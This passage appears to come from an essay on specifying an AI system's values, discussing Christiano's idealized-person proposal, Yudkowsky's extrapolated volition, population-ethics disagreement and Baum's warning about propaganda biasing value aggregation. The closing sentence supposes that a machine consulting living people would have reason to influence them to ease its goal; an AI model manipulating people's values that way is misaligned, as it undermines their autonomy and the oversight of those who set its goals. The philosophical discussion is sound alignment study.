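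If this works, the good has a formal specification that nobody had to fill in by hand. It also answers McDowell's objection, because the imagined person can use judgement on cases that no rule covers. But the engineers must choose the right procedure. Spizzirri points out that philosophers who think rational procedures determine what is moral, such as Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas, disagree about what conclusions those procedures would lead to. Moore's question also still applies, since someone can sensibly ask whether what the imagined person would choose is good.

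Christiano's definition also has to identify the right person. Many mathematical models could match the recorded data and still behave differently in a situation as strange as thinking for a million years. The same difficulty arises with smiles in Yudkowsky's two sets of pictures. Even the correct model might go mad, or come to accept something that the original person would have found horrifying.

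Yudkowsky's version depends on people's wishes agreeing once they are better informed, which may not happen. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, describes disagreement about the ideal size of the future population as "near-total". The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if no more people came into existence, whereas someone who wants the greatest total welfare may want as many happy people as possible. Some of this disagreement might disappear if everyone knew the same facts and arguments, but Benatar and his critics have already heard most of one another's arguments. If they never agreed, the machine would leave population size to whatever happened without its help.

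Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that anyone who can change a society's values can change the values of an AI system that copies them. If engineers announced that they would record everyone's values in five years, a government could spend those years on propaganda. Extrapolation might undo some of the effect, because people who knew more would recognize false claims, but it might not undo a change in what they cared about.

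Designers could reduce this risk by using values recorded before anyone knew about the project. The procedure would then start from one generation's views, even if later generations had learned more. If the procedure consulted living people instead, the machine could influence them, and it would have reason to do so if that made its goal easier to achieve.
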